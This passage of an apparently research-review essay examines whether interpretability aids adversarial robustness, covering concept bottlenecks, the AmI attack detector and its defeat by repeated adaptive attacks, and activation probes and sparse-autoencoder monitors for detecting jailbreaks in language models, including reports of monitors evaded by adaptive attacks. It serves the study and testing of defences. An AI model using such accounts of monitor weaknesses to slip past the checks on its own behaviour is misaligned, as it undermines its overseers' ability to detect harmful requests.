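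These gains are real, but they hold only over a narrow range of perturbation sizes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.005 is about 1.3 brightness steps, less than a sixth of the usual limit of 8/255. The gains on the birds also disappeared after adversarial training, which left the ordinary network about 9 points ahead of the bottlenecks. It was also ahead under two other attacks that were not used in its training. The most robust bird classifier in this study was therefore an adversarially trained network without a bottleneck.

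The results on digits provide little evidence about bottlenecks of any kind, because Sinha and colleagues and Rasheed and colleagues both used a version of MNIST in which ten of the concepts are the digit labels themselves. The concept predictor is then an ordinary digit classifier with a few extra outputs, and the final layer only has to copy its prediction.

It is also unclear whether the meaning of the concepts produced the gain on the birds. All birds of a species have the same labels, so the 112 attributes form a binary code for each species. Learning to output a long code may make a network harder to fool even if the code means nothing. Replacing the attributes with random codes of the same length would test this, since the architecture and the amount of compression would stay the same. Every attack in the study used gradients, so gradient masking could also explain some of the advantage.

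The two studies, which seem to disagree about whether bottlenecks are robust, measured different things. One counted concepts that changed while the answer stayed the same, and the other counted wrong answers. A single model could do badly on the first measure and well on the second, as the "black wings" example shows.

### Attacks through an image generator

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, used a new kind of test to try to explain the disagreement. They took an image generator, which turns a list of numbers called a latent code into a picture, and added a layer of named concepts partway through. They could then change a picture in two ways. A latent change adds a small amount to the code and alters the picture continuously. A concept change reverses chosen attributes, such as a bird's wing colour, before the generator finishes the picture.

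They showed the resulting pictures to an ordinary ResNet-50 and to a bottleneck built on the same network, and counted how often each changed its answer. They kept only pictures on which the two had agreed at the start. The table gives some of the results for generated birds, with random changes:

| Change | Ordinary (%) | Bottleneck (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent, size 0.05 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| Latent, size 0.3 | 74.6 | 76.6 |
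| One concept | 42.7 | 45.0 |
| Five concepts | 77.7 | 80.1 |
| Ten concepts | 90.0 | 90.4 |

The bottleneck changed its answer more often in all nine settings, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. With nine tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive can be as high as 37%. After correction for the number of tests, only the difference for five concepts remained significant. The tests used five random, possibly overlapping subsets of 200 pictures and a single pair of trained models, so they show how much the result depends on the choice of pictures but not whether it would hold after retraining.

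Reversing five of a bird's 15 attributes may well turn it into another species, in which case a good classifier should change its answer. Nobody checked whether the correct answer had stayed the same, so some of these pictures may not be adversarial examples.

The second data set, RIVAL-10, has ten easily distinguished classes and 18 attributes. Neither model changed its answer on more than 0.02% of pictures after any latent change, so this test could not distinguish them. On the bird pictures, Zhang and colleagues also tested a different interpretable design, which compares parts of a picture with learned examples. It changed its answer more often than the ordinary network in all four settings they tried.

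They then replaced the random changes with a gradient attack that ran through the generator and the classifier together. The table shows how often each model kept its answer:

| What the attacker changed | Limit | Ordinary (%) | Bottleneck (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5 | 37.5 |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8.0 | 23.5 |
| Concepts | 0.01 | 72.0 | 60.5 |
| Concepts | 0.03 | 44.0 | 41.0 |

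The bottleneck held up better when the attacker changed the latent code and worse when the attacker changed the concepts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck suppresses some kinds of variation but creates a new vulnerability. The second claim is doubtful, because the attacker changed the generator's concepts, not the classifier's, and both classifiers saw only the finished pictures. A model that decides by concepts should respond more strongly when the concepts in a picture change, and some of this response may be correct.

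If this test used 200 pictures, like the others, the three-point gap in the last row is only six pictures. The 15.5-point gap under the stronger latent attack is too large to dismiss this way, but it is puzzling because the bottleneck did slightly worse under random latent changes. The bottleneck may actually be less vulnerable to worst-case latent changes, or its gradients may guide the attack less well. An attack that doesn't use gradients would help decide between these explanations.

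### The role of similar classes

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the benefit of a bottleneck depends on how alike the classes are. They added ten classes to RIVAL-10, either similar to the existing ones or dissimilar, and repeated the test with random latent changes. They also repeated it with DenseNet-161, another image network, in place of ResNet-50. For changes of size 0.5, the percentages of changed answers were:

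| Network | Added classes | Ordinary | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Similar | 9.9 | 7.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Dissimilar | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | Similar | 9.1 | 12.2 |
| DenseNet-161 | Dissimilar | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Every model was much less stable when classes were similar, and class similarity affected stability far more than adding a bottleneck did. With ResNet-50, the bottleneck helped when classes were similar, and the paper recommends bottlenecks for such tasks. But with DenseNet-161, the bottleneck did worse. The bird results also count against the recommendation, because the 200 species are very similar classes and the bottleneck model was slightly less stable on them under random changes.

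The number of concepts had no consistent effect either. When Zhang and colleagues reversed ten concepts at random on the original ten classes, the bottleneck with 27 concepts was marginally more stable than the ordinary network, and the one with 36 was slightly less stable. Rasheed and colleagues had also found that accuracy under attack rose and fell as they added concepts to the digits.

The definitions support the explanation for the earlier disagreement, since robustness of the concepts and robustness of the answer are separate properties. The experiments by Zhang and colleagues support it only indirectly. Both earlier studies attacked the pixels of real images and used concept predictors trained on concept labels, while Zhang and colleagues used generated images and added their bottlenecks to already trained networks. They acknowledge both limits and say that their tests don't replace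 attacks on pixels.

### A distance that cannot exist

In *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, Sridhar (2026) measured robustness in the concept layer as the smallest change to the concept scores that would change the predicted class. As in the worked example, this is the correct class's lead divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weights. The model identified 15 of the CUB species from 312 concepts, each with a score between 0 and 1. The defence adds a term to the training loss that rewards increasing the smallest change. According to the abstract, it raised this change from 0.46 to over 4,200 and kept accuracy within 2.2% of the original.

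The model with a distance of 4,249 was 61.6% accurate, compared with 72.2% for the undefended model. The model that lost only two points was a different one, with a distance of 14.3.

The larger figure is also impossible as a distance between lists of concepts. Two lists are furthest apart when all 312 scores differ by 1, and their distance is then

√312 ≈ 17.7

If the nearest wrong answer to a correctly classified image were more than 17.7 away, the model would give the same answer for every possible list of concepts. If the species were equally common, it would then be right about one time in 15, not 61.6% of the time.

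Even 14.3 is too large to be typical. If two correctly classified images of different species are each 14.3 away from the nearest wrong answer, their lists must be at least 28.6 apart, which is again more than 17.7.

A very large value can still be a sign that the final layer barely uses the concepts. Suppose we change the weights in the three-concept example to (0.001, 0, 0) for A and (0, 0, 0.001) for B, and give A a constant bonus of 1.6. A's lead is still about 1.6, but the smallest change to the concepts that flips the answer is now about 1,130. This is because the layer now answers A almost regardless of the concepts, not because it uses them more reliably.

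Sridhar's training term makes this kind of failure possible. It squares the distance from a boundary, so it gives the same reward whether an image is far on the right side or the wrong side. The term would give a large reward for a species that always scores below another, although the model never identifies it. This could explain both the impossible distances and the drop in accuracy, to 46.0% at the strongest setting.

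The figures don't measure the concept predictor's robustness. Sridhar computed the extra term from the data set's annotated concepts, not the network's predicted scores, so the term directly trains only the final layer. An attacker who changes the pixels may still be able to set the predicted concepts to almost any values.

Sridhar argues that the protection carries over to pixels, on the assumption that the concept predictor is Lipschitz. This means that a pixel change of length d moves the concepts by at most L · d, for some constant L. It follows that

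pixel change needed ≥ concept change needed / L

The inequality is correct, but the strength of its guarantee depends on L, which Sridhar didn't measure. If the concepts must change by 0.57 and L is 100, it rules out only attacks with pixel changes shorter than 0.0057. The concept change can't exceed 17.7, so a strong guarantee would require a small L, and the defence doesn't train for one.

Sridhar also claims that a larger concept change always needs a larger pixel change. This doesn't follow, because L is only an upper limit on how fast the concepts can move, and some may move much more slowly. Suppose a pixel change of length 1 can move "hooked beak" by 10 but "long tail" by only 0.1. Moving the beak score by 1 takes a pixel change of 0.1, while moving the tail score by 0.5 takes a pixel change of 5. A defence that forced the attacker to make the first change instead of the second would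 double the concept change required but make the pixel change required 50 times smaller.

The only results for pixels come from two photographs of albatrosses, one with an attack on the tail and one with noise on the breast. On both, the undefended model changed its answer and the defended one didn't. Two chosen examples can't establish a success rate. An adaptive pixel attack on the whole test set would measure robust accuracy without knowing L or calculating distances between concepts.

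## Detecting attacks by checking concepts

An easily fooled classifier could still be safe to use if a separate check caught the attacks. One proposed check is whether the classifier's answer rests on concepts that people would use. For example, if it labels a photograph "zebra" but nothing in its activations suggests stripes, the input is suspicious.

This check can raise a false alarm when a network classifies an unaltered photograph correctly. Ilyas and colleagues found that ordinary networks also use invisible patterns to classify such photographs, so a right answer may have little to do with the concepts people would use. The check can also miss an attack if the attacker manages to change the concepts along with the answer.

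Kim and colleagues suggested an alarm of this kind in an appendix to their 2017 paper on concept directions. They score a concept by the share of a class's images for which moving the activations in the concept's direction raises the class score. For photographs of zebras, "striped" scores high. They used a one-step attack to make a network label random noise and photographs of other things as zebras, with changes to the photographs that were too small to see. For both sets of images, the concept scores were distributed differently from those of real zebras. They imagined storing the usual scores for every class and raising an alert for images that depart from them, but warned that this might not be enough for a defence.

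The score is a fraction computed over many images, so a single image gives only a yes or no for each concept. A working alarm would have to collect many suspicious images or check many concepts at once. Kim and colleagues did not measure how many attacks such an alarm would catch or how many false alarms it would raise, and they did not design their attack to keep the "striped" score normal.

### Neurons for eyes, noses and mouths

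Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, turned the idea into AmI, a detector of attacks on face recognition. They reasoned that a network should recognise a person by visible attributes such as the eyes and nose. An adversarial change leaves those attributes almost the same, so they argued that the wrong answer must come from elsewhere in the network.

They first looked for the neurons tied to each of four attributes: the left eye, the right eye, the nose and the mouth. To find the nose neurons, they replaced the nose in one photograph with other people's noses. Neurons whose activations changed by more than the median for their layer passed this first test, called substitution. To screen out any neurons that respond to almost any change, they then ran a second test, called preservation. They pasted the original nose onto other faces and kept the neurons whose activations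 changed by no more than the median. Only neurons that passed both tests counted as nose neurons.

If the two tests were unrelated, about a quarter of a layer's neurons would pass both by chance for any one photograph. Tao and colleagues therefore used ten photographs and took a majority vote. In VGG-Face, a widely used face recogniser, this left fewer than 20 neurons per attribute in each layer, out of 64 to 4,096. They call these neurons witnesses. A small classifier that used only the witnesses' activations was 93.5% to 99% accurate at detecting whether an attribute was present in test images from one data set. As with any probe, this doesn't show that the network uses the witnesses to identify people.

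The next step was to build a second version of the network, without retraining, in which the witnesses count for more. Each witness's activation is multiplied by

2.15 − e^(−x/β)

where x is the activation's height above the minimum, in standard deviations, and β is a setting with a default of 60. At x = 5, the factor is about 1.23. Other neurons whose activations are above the witnesses' average are multiplied by e^(−x/100), where x is now the height above that average. At x = 5, this reduces them by only about 5%. In the pooling layers, which shrink the image as it passes through the network, Tao and colleagues also cropped the edges of the other neurons' activation maps and stretched the rest back to the original size.

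Both versions of the network then classify every photograph. If they identify different people, AmI flags the photograph as an attack. Tao and colleagues tested AmI on seven types of attack, with 100 images for each type and choice of target. It detected 94% of attacks on average and raised a false alarm on 9.91% of ordinary photographs. An earlier detector that reduces colour depth and smooths the image detected 55% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 23.3% of ordinary photographs.

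It is unclear how much of this success depended on the eyes, nose and mouth. Without the strengthening step, the detector still caught 71% to 99% of attacks, depending on the type, with a false alarm rate of 7.87%. The remaining steps, weakening and cropping, could affect more than 90% of the neurons in every pooling layer, whichever neurons the researchers had chosen as witnesses. Slightly stretching a network's activation maps may disrupt an adversarial pattern even if nobody knows which neurons respond to facial features.

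Some evidence suggests that the choice of witnesses mattered. When Tao and colleagues left out the witnesses for one attribute, false alarms rose to between 18% and 27%, though detection changed little. The right neurons may therefore help the second network recognise ordinary faces. Testing whether they also help catch attacks would require repeating the experiment with the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

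### How many alarms are real

A detector that catches 94% of attacks with about 10% false alarms sounds useful, but most real inputs are not attacks. Suppose one input in 1,000 is an attack. Of 100,000 inputs, 100 are attacks and AmI catches 94 of them. The other 99,900 are ordinary, and 9.91% of these, or about 9,900, also set off the alarm. So

share of alarms that are real = 94 / (94 + 9,900) ≈ 0.94%

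Someone who investigated every alarm would find about 105 ordinary photographs for each attack. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.094%, roughly a hundredth of AmI's rate. Catching every attack would add only six real alarms, so it would hardly help.

The share of AmI's alarms that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are. If one input in ten were an attack, just over half of the alarms would be real. A false alarm may also do very little harm, for example if the system only asks for a second photograph. But detection rates measured on equal numbers of attacks and ordinary inputs are a poor guide to how a detector would perform where attacks are rare.

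### An attacker who can try again

*Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* (Carlini, 2019) answered its title's question with a one-word abstract, "No." The attacker made each adversarial image using only the original network. If AmI caught the image, the attacker made another, and repeated this until an image fooled both versions of the network in the same way. This always worked eventually, with a median of 25 attempts, so AmI's detection rate was 0%.

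The changes were also small. Tao and colleagues did not state a limit in their paper, but told Carlini they meant 0.01, about a third of the usual L∞ limit.

The figures of 94% and 0% are compatible because Tao and colleagues measured how often an attack fails the first time, while Carlini measured whether an attacker who can keep trying ever fails. If every attempt has the same independent chance of getting through, a median of 25 attempts means a chance of about 2.7% each time, so AmI would still catch about 97% of single attempts.

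For security, the second question usually matters more. A system could lock people out after a few alarms, but an attacker with a copy of the network and the detector can make the failed attempts in private, and Tao and colleagues had published their code. Carlini chose a new wrong identity at random for each attempt, so the result applies to an attacker who only needs to be mistaken for someone else. Someone trying to unlock a particular person's phone has a harder task, which this test did not measure. Carlini expected an adaptive attack to be much more efficient.

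### A different setting for every attack

Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, ran AmI again and could not reproduce its detection rates with the default setting of β. They could match the reported figures exactly, but only by choosing a new β for nearly every attack. In the table, each attack with a target has two versions, which differ in how the attacker chose the wrong identity:

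| Attack | Reported by Tao and colleagues (%) | Ma and Ye, β = 60 (%) | β that matches the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on the image, first version | 97 | 19 | 8 |
| Patch on the image, second version | 98 | 40 | 8 |
| Patterned glasses, first version | 85 | 36 | 19 |
| Patterned glasses, second version | 85 | 44 | 16.5 |
| One-step | 91 | 66 | 12 |
| Many-step | 90 | 61 | 14 |

Ma and Ye conclude that the high detection rates came from adjusting β. If they are right, the 94% does not describe any single detector, since a defender can't choose the setting before knowing which attack is coming. The 9.91% false-alarm rate may also come from a different setting than some of the detection rates.

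They then generated 6,705 images with Carlini's published attack code. At the default setting, three of these fooled both versions of the network in the same way. With β = 5, AmI caught all three, but it also flagged 4,948 (92%) of the 5,385 images that had not fooled the original network, so it would probably have caught the three even if it couldn't tell attacks from other images. The smaller β strengthens the witnesses much more (at x = 5, the factor rises from 1.23 to 1.78), which made the second network disagree with the first about nearly everyone.

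The 92% was measured on failed attacks rather than clean photographs, so it is not a normal false-alarm rate. The rate for clean photographs at β = 5 would be more informative. The three images were also made to attack the old setting. A fair test of the new setting would let the attacker create new attacks against it.

Part of this re-evaluation is hard to interpret. In the run with the default setting, only 13 of 4,264 images fooled the original network, but in the full set, 1,320 of 6,705 did. Changing β affects only the second network, so it can't explain the difference. Either the 2,441 images missing from the default run included nearly all of the successful attacks, or something else changed between the runs. Ma and Ye also found that detection varied with the operating system and software framework, though they compared only four to six images in each environment.

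### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Like many detectors, AmI looked much better in its first tests than in later ones. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to be suspicious of strong first results.

A detector, meaning a classifier that may refuse to answer, is robust for an image x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every changed version within ε, either gives the right answer or refuses. Refusing the original x counts as an error, which rules out a detector that rejects everything. Tramèr proved that anyone with a robust detector at distance ε can build a classifier that never refuses and is robust at distance ε/2.

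Given an image z, which may be an attacked version of x, the new classifier first runs the detector on z. If the detector accepts z, the classifier returns the detector's label. If the detector rejects z, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and returns the detector's label for that image.

To see why this works, suppose the attacker has changed x into z by moving it at most ε/2. If the detector accepts z, its answer is right, because z is within ε of x. If it refuses, the search will find an image it accepts, because the detector accepts x, which is within ε/2 of z. The search may find a different image, but that image is also within ε/2 of z and therefore within ε of x, so the detector labels it correctly. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

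Nobody could run this search on a real network, because there are too many images to check. But the proof helps us judge whether a claim about a detector is plausible. The new classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr cites evidence that robust classifiers are limited by data rather than computing power. So a detector that works at 8/255 should surprise us about as much as a classifier with the same robust accuracy at 4/255.

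Tramèr applied the test to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than the best ones known. To put the detectors' results in comparable form, Tramèr subtracted the ordinary errors, missed attacks and false alarms from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 detector, this gave

100% − 5% − 19% − 20% = 56%

at an L2 limit of 4.0. That implies a classifier with 56% robust accuracy at a limit of 2.0, where the best known classifier reached only 10%. The researchers behind this detector had used adaptive attacks, but probably not strong enough ones. Most of the others had tested only a fixed set of attacks.

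Robust classifiers have improved since then, but not enough to make all of these results believable. Another CIFAR-10 detector reportedly reached at least 81% robust accuracy at 20/255, which implies at least 81% at 10/255. The most robust model on RobustBench reaches about 75%, even at the easier limit of 8/255.

The detector by Jha and colleagues, one of the two that passed Tramèr's test, used attribution, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to the answer. It passed because its claimed robustness on ImageNet, at least 30% at a distance of 2/255, was low compared with the 55% that ordinary robust classifiers reached at half that distance.

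The theorem makes no assumption about how a detector works, so it covers checks on concepts as much as any statistical test. Knowing which neurons respond to noses can help detection only as far as it would also help to build a robust classifier. Apart from making computation easier, detection can at most double the distance at which a model is protected. Defences with mathematical guarantees seem to show roughly this doubling. The best guaranteed accuracy for classifiers on CIFAR-10 was 39% at a distance of 4/255, and a detector achieved 37% at 8/255.

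### Named features and plain probes

Attackers of chatbots usually have no distance limit, so we can't predict how well a monitor for a language model will work by comparing ε and ε/2. Such a monitor reads the model's activations as it processes a prompt and estimates whether the user wants something harmful. The simplest version is a linear probe trained on harmful and harmless prompts. Other versions use the features of a sparse autoencoder.

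A classifier limited to a few features with clear meanings could plausibly detect unfamiliar attacks better than a probe. A probe can use every dimension of the activations, so it may learn accidental quirks of its training prompts. A classifier with only a few features has fewer ways to fit those quirks.

Some early evidence from Anthropic supported this. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained both kinds of classifier to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. On test prompts translated into other languages or encoded, the feature-based classifier scored 0.96 and the one using raw activations scored 0.90. However, raw activations did slightly better on prompts written by people, which may be the more realistic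 test of unfamiliar input because the researchers had generated the training prompts artificially. They presented all these results as preliminary.

Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on only the part of the activations that the autoencoder had failed to reproduce. It did about as well as the other two classifiers, so information about harm was not confined to the named features. However, they suggest that weak traces of those features may have remained in the leftover part.

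Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the argument more directly in 2025, using the language model Gemma 2 9B. Their training prompts included four jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training, and their test prompts included two others. They also added harmless requests that contained harmful text, such as a request to repeat that text in capital letters. Each prompt's label depended on what the user wanted, not on whether the model complied.

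The linear probe's AUC was above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single autoencoder feature couldn't properly separate even the training prompts. Combinations of about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed about half of the gap. A linear probe's AUC was also lower on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activations, by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder had lost information that mattered mainly for detecting unfamiliar attacks.

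Smith and colleagues offer several explanations. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the autoencoder may have failed to learn the right ones. The autoencoder may also represent accidental patterns as clearly as meaningful ones, in which case using only a few features would not prevent reliance on accidental patterns. Because of this and other work, the team gave lower priority to research on improving sparse autoencoders.

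Because the linear probe scored almost perfectly, the test could show only whether the features would match it, not whether they could do better. Being able to read the features didn't improve detection, but it did help the researchers check the training data. They noticed that only the harmless prompts contained questions, and they removed this and other clues before training either kind of monitor, so the probe benefited too.

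Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared autoencoder probes with plain probes on 113 classification tasks, most of them unrelated to safety. They picked whichever of several methods did best on validation data, then applied it to new data. Including autoencoder probes among the methods gave no consistent benefit, even with very few training examples or very unequal classes. In a direct comparison, autoencoder probes also did no better than a plain probe when some labels were wrong. In the image classifiers of *Beyond Interpretability*, by contrast, features with a single meaning helped a great deal when most labels were wrong.

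Plain probes also generally did better on eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example because the text was in another language. For one task, recognising the phrase "living room", one of the eight features in the autoencoder probe responded to objects related to scientific experiments. Another language model ranked the features by how relevant their descriptions were, and keeping only the top one raised the AUC on the changed data by 0.024. The same method raised it by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment, but a third task seemed to need all eight features. A probe that uses a dictionary of named features can therefore still include irrelevant ones, though the descriptions can help people remove them.

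The Anthropic results and the later ones may not conflict. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, notes that such studies differ in how they select features, how they combine information from different parts of the prompt, and which plain probe they compare against. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the apparent advantage of features combined across a whole prompt shrank when the plain probe could also use the whole prompt. The survey calls for a study that varies these choices while keeping the model, layer and data the same.

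Understandable directions may still help if researchers choose them differently. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, collected a model's activations as it played harmful and harmless characters, and found the main directions in which those activations varied. Across ten data sets, probes restricted to these directions generalised better than probes on the full activations. The improvement could come from what the directions mean or from how few there are. If probes restricted to an equally small set of arbitrary directions generalised less well, the meaning would explain the improvement.

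### A concept for harm and a concept for jailbreaks

In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) built a detector that uses two concepts instead of a large dictionary. They argue that a jailbreak prompt still activates a language model's concept of harmful content, but also activates a second concept that pushes the model to comply. A prompt that activates both is probably a jailbreak.

They find the "toxic" direction by pairing 30 harmful prompts with 30 harmless ones and taking the main direction in which their activations differ. The "jailbreak" direction comes from comparing jailbreak prompts with plain harmful ones in the same way. For a new prompt with activations h, JBShield calculates

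toxic score = cos(h − harmless average, toxic direction)

jailbreak score = cos(h − harmful average, jailbreak direction)

using the layer that best separates the two sets of prompts in each case. It raises an alarm if both scores exceed their thresholds. Across five open models and nine types of jailbreak, its average accuracy was 0.95.

To show what the directions mean, Zhang and colleagues list the words that the model associates with them. In one model, the toxic direction often gave "caution" and "warning", and the jailbreak direction gave "sure" and "understood". For other attacks, the words made little sense. One toxic direction gave "bekan" and "pdata", and another gave "sure". The procedure finds whatever differs most between two sets of prompts, and the researchers chose the name "toxic" for the result.

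One of the JBShield paper's own tests suggests that the label "toxic" is sometimes wrong. The researchers replaced the harmful request in each of 850 jailbreak prompts with a harmless one, so the toxic concept should have been absent. JBShield found it in 3% to 9% of the prompts on three models, but in 81% on Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B. The paper describes this as a slight decline, though accuracy on those two models was only 19%. Their "toxic" direction evidently responded to the style of a jailbreak as well as to harmful content. Someone who trusted the label would think the model had detected a dangerous request when the prompt was only an unusual way of asking for a safe one.

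The average accuracy of 0.95 also applies to familiar attacks, since JBShield had 30 examples of each type for calibration. Zhang and colleagues tried unfamiliar attacks on Mistral-7B by calibrating with one type of jailbreak and testing on another. Accuracy was above 0.84 in most cases. For an attack called Puzzler, accuracy was about 0.75, but the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flagged prompts that are attacks, was below 0.2.

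Those two figures can't both come from a test with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, because an accuracy of 0.75 would then mean an F1 score of at least 0.67. Both figures are possible if only a small share of the test prompts were attacks. The paper attributes the low F1 score to false alarms. With so few attacks, even a moderate false-alarm rate would produce more false alarms than correct detections, as in the base-rate calculation for AmI.

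*Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) describes a later detector, FrameShield, which separates the goal of a request from the way it is framed and looks for framing unlike that of harmless prompts. In most cases it did only slightly worse on requests whose goals were absent from its calibration data.

### Unfamiliar prompts and everyday use

Other linear probes have done worse than the near-perfect one that Smith and colleagues trained. *Before the Last Token* (2026) tested probes that read only the activations at the end of a prompt. These probes caught 96% to 100% of direct harmful requests from two standard collections. They also recognised requests from a third collection, but missed many of the same requests when the researchers put them inside jailbreak templates. A lower threshold would have caught more, but would also have raised more false alarms on harmless questions about sensitive subjects.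 Smith and colleagues' best probe may have done so much better because they included other jailbreaks in their training data, or because it used the strongest response anywhere in the prompt.

Another difficulty is that a probe for harm may partly detect alarming words. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The probes clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat it, but lost much of that advantage on an independent set. A probe made for a base model still ranked prompts about as well after developers had trained the model further in two different ways, although the direction for harm had turned by up to 35 degrees. The threshold for an alarm did not carry over from one data set to another, so users would need to set a new one on their own data.

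Attackers can also evade these monitors. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 produced by adaptive attacks.

Google uses probes in Gemini despite these problems. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that existing probes for cyberattack requests failed when inputs changed from short to long. New designs handled long inputs, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as conversations with several turns. Pairing a probe with a second language model instructed to judge the input gave the best accuracy with little compute.

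Pairing a probe with a slower check can also help when attacks are rare. Suppose again that 100 of 100,000 inputs are attacks, and that a probe catches 99% of them with 1% false alarms. It raises 99 real alarms and 999 false ones, so only 9% are real. If a slower check with the same error rates then examines those 1,098 inputs, about 98 real alarms and 10 false ones remain, so 91% are real. The slower check runs on only about 1% of the traffic.

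This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. But a harmless question that sounds dangerous could easily set off both, and a well-disguised attack could get past both.

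## Predicting a model's weaknesses from its concepts

A monitor has to catch each attack as it happens. Developers would rather know beforehand where a model will fail, so that they can repair it or choose another. They might try to use models' concepts to rank the models by how easy they are to fool, or to predict a particular weakness in one model, for example that adding a baseball to a photograph of a whale will make the model answer "shark".

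### Do people understand robust models better?

To rank models this way, researchers need a score for how well people understand them. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measured this by showing participants nine images that strongly activated one unit of a network and nine that had the opposite effect. Participants then picked which of two new photographs activated the unit more. Random guessing would score 50%. The study tested 84 randomly chosen units from each of nine image networks, and 30 people judged each unit.

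One of the nine was an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which the team compared with an ordinary ResNet-50. When the examples were real photographs, people scored around 80% for all nine networks, and the training method made no practical difference. When the examples were synthetic, people scored significantly higher for the robust network than for the ordinary one, and higher than for every other network tested with synthetic examples except InceptionV1.

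The synthetic images come from following a unit's gradient to raise its activation. Robust training makes gradients look more like objects, so it should also make these images clearer. I think this is the most likely explanation for the robust network's advantage, because the advantage disappeared when people saw real photographs instead. Robust training seems to have improved the images people used to study the units without making the units more predictable.

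People's understanding was also shallow. The game used photographs with the most extreme activations. When Zimmermann and colleagues tested two of the networks with slightly less extreme ones, scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples scores fell almost to chance. An attack may depend on many moderate activations, so knowing what activates a unit most strongly may not do much to help people predict the attack.

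Scores in this game can be misleading because participants can beat chance without understanding the unit. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which contain almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, because they could still rule out the photograph that resembled the other examples. With the original examples, the scores were 83% and 80%. Relative to the new baselines, ResNet-50 gained 23 points and the transformer about 27, which reverses their order. If we divide each gain by the largest gain possible from that baseline, the two networks are almost level, at 57% or 58%. Nobody ran this check on the robust ResNet-50, so its baseline is unknown.

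Colin and colleagues replaced the game with two harder tasks, in which people either clicked where they expected a feature to respond in a new image or described the feature in words. Of the six vision transformers tested, an ordinary one trained on labelled images had the best location score, 86 on a scale where chance is 50. DINOv2, a newer general-purpose model, had the worst, 71, although people felt most confident about its features. None of the six had adversarial training, and neither this study nor the one by Zimmermann and colleagues measured accuracy under attack.

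### Studies that compare both properties

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), which proposed the defence that Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues broke, had stated the idea as a hypothesis that a model will be robust if the attacks on it typically look meaningful to people. The defence is itself a counterexample, since it failed even though many attacks on it looked meaningful.

*Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that more vulnerable models were consistently less interpretable. But one of its measures of interpretability is the size of the change needed for a successful attack. That is also a measure of robustness, so this part of the result is circular.

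*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing models of different designs, all of which estimate the emotion in a piece of music. Over ten training runs, the interpretable model tended to make much smaller errors under attack than the ordinary ones, even though it was not trained on attacked examples. Adversarial training also made the ordinary models distinctly more robust. The interpretable model's result is encouraging, but only one interpretable design was tested, so some other difference in how the model works could explain it.

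Wang and colleagues made the largest comparison, ranking 38 models, but they did not ask people what they understood. Gradient alignment also does not always rise with robustness.

### How training could create the correlation

Suppose researchers test six networks and find these scores:

| Training | Interpretability | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70 | 3 |
| Ordinary | 72 | 2 |
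| Ordinary | 74 | 1 |
| Adversarial | 80 | 50 |
| Adversarial | 82 | 49 |
| Adversarial | 84 | 48 |

Across all six networks, the correlation between interpretability and robustness is 0.94. Within each kind of training it is −1, so the more interpretable network is always easier to fool. The interpretability score only identifies which networks had adversarial training, and a developer would normally know that already.

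A better comparison would use networks with the same design and data but three strengths of adversarial training, including none. At each strength, one group of networks would train without any extra term. A second group would have a term that rewards features for responding to one compact part of the image, because Colin and colleagues found that such features were easier to understand. A third group would have a term that limits each feature to an equally small area spread across scattered patches. That should restrict the network about as much without making its features easier to understand.

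Researchers would then measure human understanding with the clicking task and robust accuracy with an adaptive attack. If the more understandable networks were also harder to fool at the same strength of adversarial training, that training could not be the whole explanation. If the scattered patches helped just as much, the benefit would probably come from the restriction rather than from the features being understandable.

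The study would need far more than six networks. Colin and colleagues tested six models and found a correlation of −0.77 between one interpretability score and performance at dividing images into objects and regions, but even that was not statistically significant. Five networks in each of the nine groups would make 45. Colin and colleagues paid about 440 people 2.95 dollars each, or about 1,300 dollars for six models, so paying participants for 45 would cost roughly 10,000 dollars.

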